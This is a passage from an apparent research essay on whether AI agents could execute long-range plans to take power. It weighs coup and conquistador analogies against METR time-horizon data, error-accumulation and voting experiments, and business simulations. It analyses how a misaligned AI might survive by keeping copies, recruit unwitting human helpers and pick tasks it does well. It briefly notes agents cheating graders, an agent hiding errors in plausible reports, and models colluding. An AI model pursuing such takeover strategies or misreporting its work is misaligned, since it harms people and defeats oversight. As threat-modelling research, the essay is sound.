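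Kokotajlo credits the conquistadors with ambitious long-term plans, but he also describes them learning about their opponents and improvising as they went. Such a plan is closed-loop, and feedback helped Cortés far more than it helped the Russian units advancing on Kyiv. He could see which cities resented the Aztecs and which tactics worked. After the escape from Tenochtitlan, he had time and a safe place to rebuild his army.

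The Aztecs also learned, but suffered heavily in doing so. According to *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, they had excellent information about Cortés's movements from the beginning, but did not understand what cannon, cavalry and ships could do until they had fought against them. They could have ambushed him on the causeways before he entered the city. After he left, the empire had nearly a year to prevent his return, but failed.

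For an AI that was opportunistic in this way, following a fixed plan reliably for several months would matter less than being able to survive mistakes. An agent that made a serious error every week might still be dangerous if it could recover from each one.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Coup plotters start with advantages that an AI agent may not have. They already belong to the state, and many command armed soldiers who are used to obeying them. An AI could forge orders or broadcasts to make a coup look inevitable, but officers might check them by calling one another. Few officers would gladly risk their lives for a government run by software. The AI would probably need a human leader, unless the armed forces had already given AI systems control of their weapons or communications.

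The success rate of coups also comes from attempts that plotters made where and when the government looked vulnerable. Powell and Thyne found only 12 attempts in Europe in 61 years, four of which succeeded. Holding a capital for seven days is also a much smaller achievement than taking permanent control of a country, let alone the world.

The conquest of Mexico is a poor match for an AI seizing power in other ways. The Aztecs had little or no warning of what Europeans had done elsewhere, while governments and companies can study AI systems before giving them much power. Cortés could also retreat to a friendly city beyond the reach of his enemies, but an AI needs electricity and computers, which its operators can cut off unless it has copied itself elsewhere.

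Some of the differences favour the AI. If the retreat from Tenochtitlan in 1520 had gone slightly worse, Cortés could have been killed, ending his campaign. An AI with copies on several computers could lose most of them and continue with the same knowledge and skills. Its human helpers might also not know that an AI was recruiting them, so they might be much less alarmed than the Tlaxcalans would have been by a foreign army.

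## How AI agents' success falls as tasks get longer

Researchers can give an AI agent the same task many times and count the failures, which nobody can do with Cortés's campaign. An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it run commands, use tools and act on the results. METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, has tested agents on tasks that take people from a second to several days. Its results can be used to estimate directly how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

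### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled people to do each task with the same instructions and tools that the AI agents get. Most are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. METR defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, a kind of average that limits the effect of one very slow attempt. It then runs each agent on each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, human reviewers also check suspicious runs in case an agent has cheated the marking program.

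For each agent, METR fits a curve to the results. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's 50% time horizon, and the length at which it crosses 80% is the 80% time horizon. METR uses a logistic curve, which can take this form:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T50)^β)

S(t) is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes people time t, T50 is its 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the odds of success halve each time task length doubles. The agent then succeeds on 50% of tasks at its time horizon, 33% of tasks twice that long and 20% of tasks four times that long.

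A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks that the agents complete, so an agent with a 40-hour horizon might take a day to finish a task that takes a person 40 hours.

A plan's duration in weeks also differs from the amount of work it contains. If an AI sends a message and waits three weeks for the answer, it has done a few minutes of work. If it works without a break for six weeks at five times human speed, it does about 5,000 hours of human work, or nearly two and a half years for one employee. Comparing a "six-week plan" with a time horizon therefore requires knowing how much work the plan contains.

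METR also counts a task as long only if people could not easily split it up. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, whereas debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem, is a long task. By this definition, sending the same fraudulent message to a million people is a short task, but building an unfamiliar weapon is a long one.

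### From one hour to about a work week

METR published its first time horizons in March 2025. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes. Horizons had been doubling about every seven months. A year later, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, because it had too few tasks of that length.

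*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results on 20 November with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a work week. Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. A 40-hour week is roughly 40 times the 2025 record of 59 minutes, but the comparison is only approximate because METR changed the tasks in between.

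The new horizons are based on weaker measurements of human time, because METR mostly estimated how long people would need for the new tasks instead of timing them. In a March 2026 note about its older tasks, METR found that 80% of such estimates were within a factor of four of the true time. If the new estimates are about as good, a task listed at 40 hours might take 10 hours or 160. Some of these errors will cancel out across many tasks, unless the people making the estimates tend to guess too high.

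Models did much worse when METR tested their judgment. It asked them to design new tests of AI that its researchers could use, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on test design, while a year earlier it had rated every model clearly below it. But METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so progress on them is hard to predict.

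One likely reason for the gap is how companies train the models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, works well in coding and maths because a program can check the answer at once. It is harder to use where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

A harmful plan would probably need both work with quick feedback and work with slow feedback. An AI that tries to break into a computer soon finds out whether it got in, but if it recruits a human helper, it may not learn for weeks whether the helper has gone to the police. Putin's invasion of Ukraine shows how badly a planner can misjudge people's loyalties. METR's original tasks also had loose limits on resources and no opponent, which made them more like digging a tunnel than like that invasion.

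### Ord's half-life for AI agents

A time horizon gives one point on the curve. To judge a plan much longer than the horizon, one also needs the curve's shape. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest possibility, which is that an agent's hazard rate stays constant. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. If it never changes, success halves with every additional T50 of work:

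S(t) = 0.5^(t/T50)

Radioactive atoms decay the same way, so T50 is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This is the p^n formula for a conjunctive plan, with hours in place of steps. Ord thought the curve's good fit to METR's data suggested that agents fail at long tasks for a similar reason, because they have to get every one of many parts right and are not very good at recovering from their mistakes.

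Under this model, an agent is highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than its 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to 35 minutes. When horizons were doubling every seven months, Ord calculated that the 99% horizon would take about four years to reach the current 50% horizon. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would take about 22 months.

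Ord noticed that the people in METR's data did not fit the constant hazard rate model. They succeeded on about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half. The model would give them only a 0.4% chance on a 12-hour task, which is eight times as long, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better than AI agents at correcting earlier mistakes. The results also combined people of different ability, which can make a constant hazard rate look like a falling one.

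### Hamilton's falling hazard rate

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard rate to change during a task:

S(t) = 0.5^((t/T50)^κ)

The shape parameter, κ, is 1 if the hazard rate stays level, below 1 if it falls and above 1 if it rises. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Each time the length of the task doubles, the hazard rate falls by 19% if κ is 0.7 and by 35% if it is 0.37. The human value gives a 22% chance of success on the 12-hour tasks, which agrees well with METR's results.

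Ord changed his mind within weeks because κ was significantly below 1 for every model, as he explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A better fit alone would not have convinced him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. He also pointed out that κ had hardly changed as models improved. Newer models have a lower hazard rate throughout a task, but the rate falls no faster than it did for older ones.

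The table compares three values of κ with a logistic curve whose β is 1, close to METR's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Length of task | κ = 1 | κ = 0.7 | κ = 0.37 | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of T50 | 93% | 87% | 74% | 91% |
| T50 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times T50 | 6% | 16% | 31% | 20% |
| 10 times T50 | 0.1% | 3% | 20% | 9% |

A low κ raises the chance of success on tasks longer than the horizon and lowers it on shorter ones. If two workers have the same T50, one with a κ of 0.37 is five times as likely as one with a κ of 1 to finish a task four times as long as that T50, but is much more likely to fail at a very short task.

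The p^n formula therefore underestimates success on long tasks, even without checkpoints. The difference is larger for an attacker who can try repeatedly. Ten independent attempts at a task four times as long as T50 would produce at least one success 48% of the time if κ is 1, and 83% of the time if κ is 0.7.

### Why a falling hazard rate may not mean better recovery

METR records whether each attempt passed, but not when a failed attempt went wrong, and its curves come from comparing short tasks with long ones. The data therefore can't show whether an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task, as might happen if it came to understand the task better.

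A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of one kind of work and a 30% chance for another, and that METR tests equal numbers of both kinds of task. The average success rate is 60% on one-hour tasks and 33% on four-hour tasks. Extrapolating from the 60% with a constant hazard rate would give only 13% on the four-hour tasks. The overall hazard rate therefore seems to fall, although it is constant within each kind of work. Ord raised this possibility in 2025.

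METR's results contain a mixture like this. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of its failure rate therefore depended on which task it had rather than on bad luck during the attempt. Experiments on single steps give a better idea of whether agents recover from their own errors.

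This variation makes the 83% figure for ten attempts too optimistic, because more attempts don't help with a task the agent always fails. But an AI that chose its own plan and knew its own abilities well could avoid the work it is bad at, and so do much better than the average for tasks of the same length. A company's agents do whatever work its employees give them, so the agents' results would understate what such an AI could achieve.

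### Why the data cannot choose between the curves

Ord reports that METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but he slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. METR tested both by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time and predicting the agents' results on it. The Weibull and most versions of the logistic did about equally well, and a logistic curve with the same slope for every model was the most accurate.

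The two curves are nearly identical where agents succeed between 20% and 80% of the time, the range where the data are most informative. They differ on very long and very short tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a T50 of about 12 hours, so testing it at four times T50 would have required 48-hour tasks, but none of METR's roughly 230 tasks at the time was longer than 30 hours.

Very easy tasks cause a different problem, because agents fail too few of them for their failure rates to be measured precisely. If METR replaced its entire collection with 230 easy tasks and ran each agent once on each task, an agent that fails 1% of the time would fail about two, and one that fails 2% of the time would fail about five. Chance or a couple of faulty tasks could easily hide that difference. For these reasons, METR does not publish 99% time horizons.

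The estimated length of task that an agent can complete with 99% reliability depends heavily on the choice of curve. Ord calculates that it is only a twentieth as long under the Weibull as under the logistic, for example one minute instead of 20.

Much of that gap must arise because the fitted curves already differ at lower levels of reliability. If both curves put the 50% horizon at 60 minutes and the 80% horizon at 15 minutes, the 99% horizon is 36 seconds on the logistic and 20 seconds on the Weibull. More data on moderately easy tasks could therefore narrow the gap. But on either of these curves, an agent that completes hour-long tasks half of the time is 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than a minute.

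Failures on easy tasks can also have odd effects on the logistic curve. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, the curve became steeper. As a result, the model's 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change only added successes.

### The statistical re-analyses of October and November 2026

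Two sets of statistical checks have since tested how far the horizons depend on METR's assumptions. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data, and allowed tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty. Their curves predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's did.

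Researchers found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily again. A tenfold increase in a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 therefore reflects much less improvement than a tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours.

In the flat stretch between two and 30 minutes, extra time seems to add almost no risk of failure. This is hard to reconcile with any theory in which each extra minute of work brings its own risk. Something else about the tasks must matter more than length, which is consistent with GPT-5 always passing some tasks and always failing others. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

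*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines METR's data on how long people take to complete the tasks. METR treats each time as exact and ignores the people who tried a task and failed. Counting the failed attempts increases the estimated task lengths and raises the horizons by 28–47%. If the times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as people usually differ, the horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time, but this possible bias remains untested.

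METR's own note mostly suggests that the true horizons are lower than its estimates. Noise in the task lengths makes the longest tasks look longer than they are. Correcting for this might cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over seven, although Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks.

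The growth in horizons therefore seems well established, though any particular estimate of a horizon could easily be wrong by a factor of two. If horizons double every 3.6 months, an error of that size changes the date at which models reach a given horizon by less than four months.

### Delegated research at OpenAI

The difference between METR's tasks and ordinary work is much larger than a factor of two. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents finish the work that the company's researchers give them. The estimated share of tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that take four to eight hours (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*, 2026).

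OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the figures do not isolate improvements in the models. The true gain was larger than the figures suggest if researchers gave agents harder work as the agents improved, and smaller if they learned which jobs to keep for themselves.

In these figures, success falls more slowly with task length than a constant hazard rate would predict. Under a constant rate, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so 46% would fall to 21%. In October it fell only to 35%. If typical tasks in the two groups took three and six hours, κ was about 0.44 in October and 0.47 in March, closer to Hamilton's value for people than to his values for AI. A mixture of easy and hard work could also explain the slower fall. Between August and October, agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs for problems, but only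 25% of the work of writing code to run finished models.

The same assumption gives rough time horizons for delegated work. The table shows them for both kinds of curve.

| Delegated work at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| 50% horizon, Weibull | 37 minutes | 2 hours 19 minutes |
| 50% horizon, logistic | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes |
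| 80% horizon, Weibull | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 80% horizon, logistic | 13 minutes | 17 minutes |

The October 50% horizon is about a seventeenth of the work week reported for METR's tasks. But its doubling time, 3.7 months on the Weibull curve or five months on the logistic, was not much longer than METR's 3.6 months. The 80% horizons are less certain, because estimating them means extending the curves to tasks far shorter than two hours.

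### Naam's critique and the replies to it

Ramez Naam (2026), an author and investor, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters have badly overestimated what AI can do outside benchmarks. He compares figures from inside OpenAI and Google with extrapolations from METR's chart. He puts the 80% success horizon for real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolations for the same models are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The original *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superhuman, implied horizons more than 100 times as long as the real ones. He also finds that the gap widened between June and October because real horizons grew much more slowly than the forecasts.

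Other evidence supports his main point. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across kinds of valuable work, and has found that agents do worse on messy tasks. A 33-fold gap would be consistent with METR's measurements, but it would mean that people were wrong to apply them to every kind of work.

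Part of the gap may come from how METR and OpenAI count human time. METR times people who are new to the task, like a freelancer or a new employee. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who already knows the project, they will be much shorter for the same work. If a newcomer needs five times as long as an insider, the 17-fold gap at 50% success would shrink to less than fourfold.

Naam discusses three objections from critics, one of which concerns the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. His largest ratios compare real work with horizons estimated from this index, not with horizons that METR measured. He estimated that the leading models on 1 September had a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, 133 times OpenAI's horizon in real work. This estimate looks too high. If the 80% horizon is still about a quarter of the 50% horizon, a 50% horizon of one 40-hour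 work week implies an 80% horizon of only ten hours, which lowers the ratio to about 50.

Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because it has published much less than the other two. METR studied the company's internal data in November and found that AI might be doubling its pace of progress. The published version was heavily redacted, and Naam reasonably complains that outsiders can't check the finding.

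Critics also say that some delegated tasks may be impossible. Such tasks would lower the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. If a fifth of all tasks were impossible, no agent could do better than 80% even on the shortest ones. If a tenth were impossible, the October 80% horizon on the remaining tasks, estimated with the Weibull curve, would be about 19 minutes instead of ten. That nearly doubles the horizon but is far too small a change to close a 33-fold gap.

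His claim about slow growth is harder to assess, because the answer depends on the reliability level chosen and perhaps on the curve used. OpenAI's figures for March and October imply that the 80% horizon rose by less than a third if the logistic curve is right, but tripled if the Weibull curve is right. The 50% horizon grew quickly on both curves. In an earlier report, from September, OpenAI said it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. This is compatible with a 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours, because the intern works under human direction and the 35% rate covers only work done without help.

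Naam's figures give some support to the view that long AI plans are unlikely to work. An AI acting against its operators' wishes could not ask them for help, so success without help is the right measure for it. If it is 80% reliable only on tasks that take a person up to 16 minutes, it would need to notice and repair many failures to get through even one day of human work. But the average covers kinds of work with different success rates, such as 79% for watching training runs and 25% for writing code to run models, and an AI trying to do harm could choose a plan made mostly of work it does well.

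## Experiments on how errors build up over many steps

Some researchers have studied the steps within long tasks to see whether mistakes build up until the work is ruined, or whether an agent can prevent or repair enough of them to finish. METR's data do not show where failed attempts went wrong.

### Following a plan that someone else wrote

An agent can fail at a long task because it chose a bad plan, lacked some knowledge or made a mistake while following a good plan. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated these mistakes by giving language models both the plan and the knowledge. Each model got a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

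Of the seven open models tested, five got the first addition right almost every time. But by turn 15, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

When accuracy is already high, a small gain per step greatly increases the length of the tasks an agent can complete. Under the p^n formula, the longest task that an agent completes with probability s has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. An agent with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy has an even chance of completing 693. A test of single steps would show a gain of only 0.9 percentage points, although the agent could complete tasks ten times as long.

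Models that reasoned in writing before they answered completed many more steps correctly. Sinha and colleagues gave each model many words at once and searched for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The longest lists were 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5 made about one error in every 10,000 steps. All of these models date from 2025, and current ones are considerably stronger.

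### Errors that lead to more errors

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, but the models without written reasoning got worse as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in a model's record with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, the largest models were still almost always right at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the more often the model's next answer was wrong.

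This effect is called self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text in the same pattern, so a long list of wrong totals makes another wrong total more likely. The hazard rate for such a model would rise during a task, whereas METR's data suggest that it falls. Larger models handled long records better but were just as prone to self-conditioning.

Reasoning removed the effect in Qwen3 models, which were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. This may be because their training rewarded correct answers rather than likely continuations, or because the software deletes old reasoning, so the model starts each turn afresh. Deleting the history also helped models that did not reason, but telling them to check their own answers only partly worked.

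Self-conditioning is therefore probably a minor problem for today's leading agents, which all reason. But agents can also carry errors forward in their files and notes. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that make a small early mistake, such as leaving a filter out of a database query, and then treat the result as correct. Their later work is consistent with the mistake, which makes it harder to find. As the task grows, they tend to patch each new problem as it appears instead of rechecking the original assumption.

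### Voting on a million moves

The idea of building a reliable system from unreliable parts is older than AI research. In his lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) treated error as a normal part of how a machine works. In his designs, several lines carry copies of the same signal, and components pass on the value most of them carry. Leverentz and Thomas (2018) write in their slides on the lectures that, with enough redundancy, the chance of error falls towards zero even though every component sometimes fails.

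Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied the idea to language models. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with 20 disks takes at least 2^20 − 1 (1,048,575) moves. A model that made one error in every 1,000 moves would have practically no chance of finishing.

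The researchers gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length. Each call received the general strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and returned the next move and the new positions. The system repeated the call until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

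1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The table uses this formula to give the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

| Lead required (k) | 1 vote in 1,000 wrong | 1 vote in 100 wrong | 1 vote in 10 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no real vote) | About 0% | About 0% | About 0% |
| 2 | 35% | About 0% | About 0% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 34% | About 0% |
| 4 | Over 99.9% | 99% | About 0% |
| 8 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 98% |

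Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and the system solved the puzzle without a single error.

The number of calls grows only slightly faster than the length of the task. It is roughly the number of moves multiplied by k, and k needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of moves. If one vote in 1,000 is wrong, raising k from three to four is enough to extend the task from a million moves to a billion, so a task 1,000 times as long needs about 1,300 times as many calls. This depends on voting after every move. If each call has to produce several moves, the number of calls needed rises exponentially with the number of moves per call, because separate attempts rarely match all the way through.

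Voting, like sending spare helicopters, works less well when failures have a shared cause. In a trial on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, two runs never got the same move wrong. But in the full puzzle, one move took 18 rounds of voting. To reduce shared errors, the system threw away badly formatted answers and very long ones, because about a tenth of the long answers were wrong. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, voting only slightly lengthened the tasks that models could complete.

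The Towers of Hanoi is an unusually favourable case. The researchers knew how to divide the puzzle into steps and gave the system a strategy, and every step was easy. The system always knew exactly where the disks were, and nobody was trying to stop it. A short conventional program can solve the same puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested execution rather than insight, though they report promising early results on multiplying large numbers, where the models chose how to split up the problem.

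A harmful plan would include much less clear-cut decisions, such as whether to trust a particular person. Voting could still help with some of them, even when a step allows only one try, because the vote comes before the action. But it cannot supply missing information or correct a false report that every copy has read.

### Random errors and consistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error differs from one attempt to the next. They put each question to a model at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

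error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around their average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the total error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 100 and two models are each off by 10 every time. The model that always answers 110 has an error-incoherence of 0, while the one that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has an error-incoherence of 1.

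The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that was random. Even when the researchers split attempts at the same question into a shorter and a longer half, a larger share of the errors in the longer half was random, though its accuracy was about the same. The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy.

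Hägele and colleagues infer that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody intended. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. If they are right, an AI that went wrong by accident would be unlikely to work towards the same harmful end for weeks. Hägele and colleagues make an exception for bad goals that developers reward by mistake during training. The argument also gives little reassurance about cases where a person deliberately sets an AI a harmful goal and keeps reminding it.

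In the LessWrong post *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that error-incoherence is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how often a model fails. An agent that failed at random on one step in a million would have the highest possible incoherence score but would complete a 10,000-step plan 99% of the time. RobertM also thinks the paper's summary gave too much weight to the few experiments in which larger models were less consistent. A commenter adds that the measure would classify a skilled player as incoherent for varying their moves to stay unpredictable.

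One of the researchers agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured, and another apologised for a hastily written blog post, which they then revised. But they stood by the link with task length. They also argued that a model whose deviations vary is safer than one that always deviates in the same direction, because its copies would not all pursue the same wrong goal.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the link between longer reasoning and random errors. On many questions, a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can, so the pattern might come from the questions and reveal nothing about the models. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that most of the random errors come from agents losing track of instructions they read much earlier. If so, repeating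 the instructions just before each decision would prevent many of these errors, but the post does not test this.

RobertM's objection is the most important one for judging long plans. Hägele and colleagues measured how models fail at tasks that people set them, which is weak evidence about how steadily a model would pursue a goal of its own. Their result also has a less comforting side, because voting removes random errors. When they averaged up to 32 answers from o4-mini, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers. They doubt this would work for an agent whose actions are irreversible, but voting on each decision before acting would avoid part of that problem.

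### Agents that run simulated businesses

Running a business is a harder test than solving a puzzle, because the right steps are unknown and a decision's results may take weeks to appear. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) put AI agents in charge of a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. Each agent began with $1 million and no customers. It set prices, bought advertising, funded research and negotiated with large clients, while competitors improved their products and customers' tastes changed. The run ended early if the company went bankrupt.

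Each of the 16 models had three runs, and 25 of the 48 runs ended in bankruptcy. The table shows six of the models and a simple rule-based program that used no language model.

| Manager | Bankruptcies | Average survival | Cash after best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 of 3 | 462 days | $12.6 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 of 3 | 294 days | $11.3 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 of 3 | 378 days | $2.4 million |
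| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0 of 3 | 500 days | $365,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 3 | 401 days | $33,000 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3 of 3 | 36 days | None |
| Simple program | – | 500 days | $15.8 million |

The agents could operate the tools, but most failed to keep growth, product quality and cash in balance. The weakest models poorly forecast their own cash four weeks ahead and spent most of their advertising money on the wrong channels. Even strong models were erratic. GPT-5.6 Sol made a lot of money in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. GPT-5.5 built up $6.6 million in its best run and then lost nearly all of it.

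Competitors that react seem to have caused the models more trouble than the length of the simulation. When Chen and colleagues cut the simulation to 50 days, every model they tested finished with less money than it started with, although some investments may have needed longer to pay off. Removing the competitors made the task much easier for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the only model they tested this way.

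The simple program kept its prices fixed, focused on a few groups of customers and adjusted little except its computing capacity. It had an unfair advantage because Chen and colleagues tried many versions in the simulator and reported the best, while each agent had to learn during its only attempt. An attacker who could rehearse a plan many times would have the same advantage.

Agents have become less likely to collapse completely. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a simulation of a vending machine business, the shortest run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet lasted about 18 simulated days. The model wrongly believed its orders had arrived and could not work out why it couldn't stock the machine. It declared the business closed, then sent alarmed emails when the daily fees continued. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a harder successor that lasts a simulated year and includes hostile suppliers and delayed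 deliveries. In a competitive test reported in Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), three newer models ran rival machines for a simulated year, and Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

Many recent failures are less obvious. In *MerchantBench* (2026), a simulation of an online shop, some agents did less and less and stopped following up their earlier decisions. *ReLiveGym* (2026) replays weeks of real events. One Claude Haiku agent assigned to write a daily digest worked normally for a week and then slept for three weeks. In another task, agents had to choose how often to wake up, and many picked an interval at the start and barely changed it, so this part of their plan was open-loop when it could have been closed-loop.

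### Why agents leave errors uncorrected

Agents often don't act on evidence of their mistakes. In 72% of the failed runs that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) analyses, the record contained evidence of the error before the failure. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the fault. More checkpoints would have done little for these agents unless they also got better at acting on what the checks revealed.

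Clear error messages make agents much more likely to recover from problems. In *ASIWorld* (2026), a survival game, almost all agents eventually recovered when they were starving or the game rejected a building site. They did much worse when nothing prompted them, and they tended to forget details they had read earlier. Taking notes can help with forgetting. In *YC-Bench* (2026), agents run a start-up but see only their last 20 turns, and those that don't write down which clients are hostile repeat expensive mistakes.

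Outside simulations, errors can stay hidden for a long time. In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) studied one agent system in everyday use and found failures that went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. In the most dangerous kind of failure, the language model turned an error into a plausible report for the user.

Estimates of how often agents recover from errors vary widely. *ReflectPO* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, a small model, later corrected only 19% of its faulty steps. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60% of the runs where they recovered from every error, 18% of those where they recovered from some, and 21% of those where they recovered from none. Partial recovery was no better than none, which would be expected if one remaining error is often enough to make the task fail. But the runs with unrepaired errors may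 also have involved harder tasks.

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) repairs errors more thoroughly by saving the agent's memory and the state of its environment together, so that the agent can return to a point before the error and try again with what it has learned. This could make an agent much more reliable on computers it controls, but it cannot undo a payment or recall a message that someone has already read.

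## The argument that long-range planning gains little for any agent

Voting and frequent checks can remove most errors of execution, but a well-executed plan can still fail because events overtake it, as they overtook Russia's plan for Kyiv. If the world is too unpredictable for anyone to plan far ahead, greater intelligence might not help much. Barak and Edelman give the fullest version of this argument in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). The two computer scientists expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking, marketing and parts of science within a few decades, but they doubt that it could use long-range strategy to take control from humanity.

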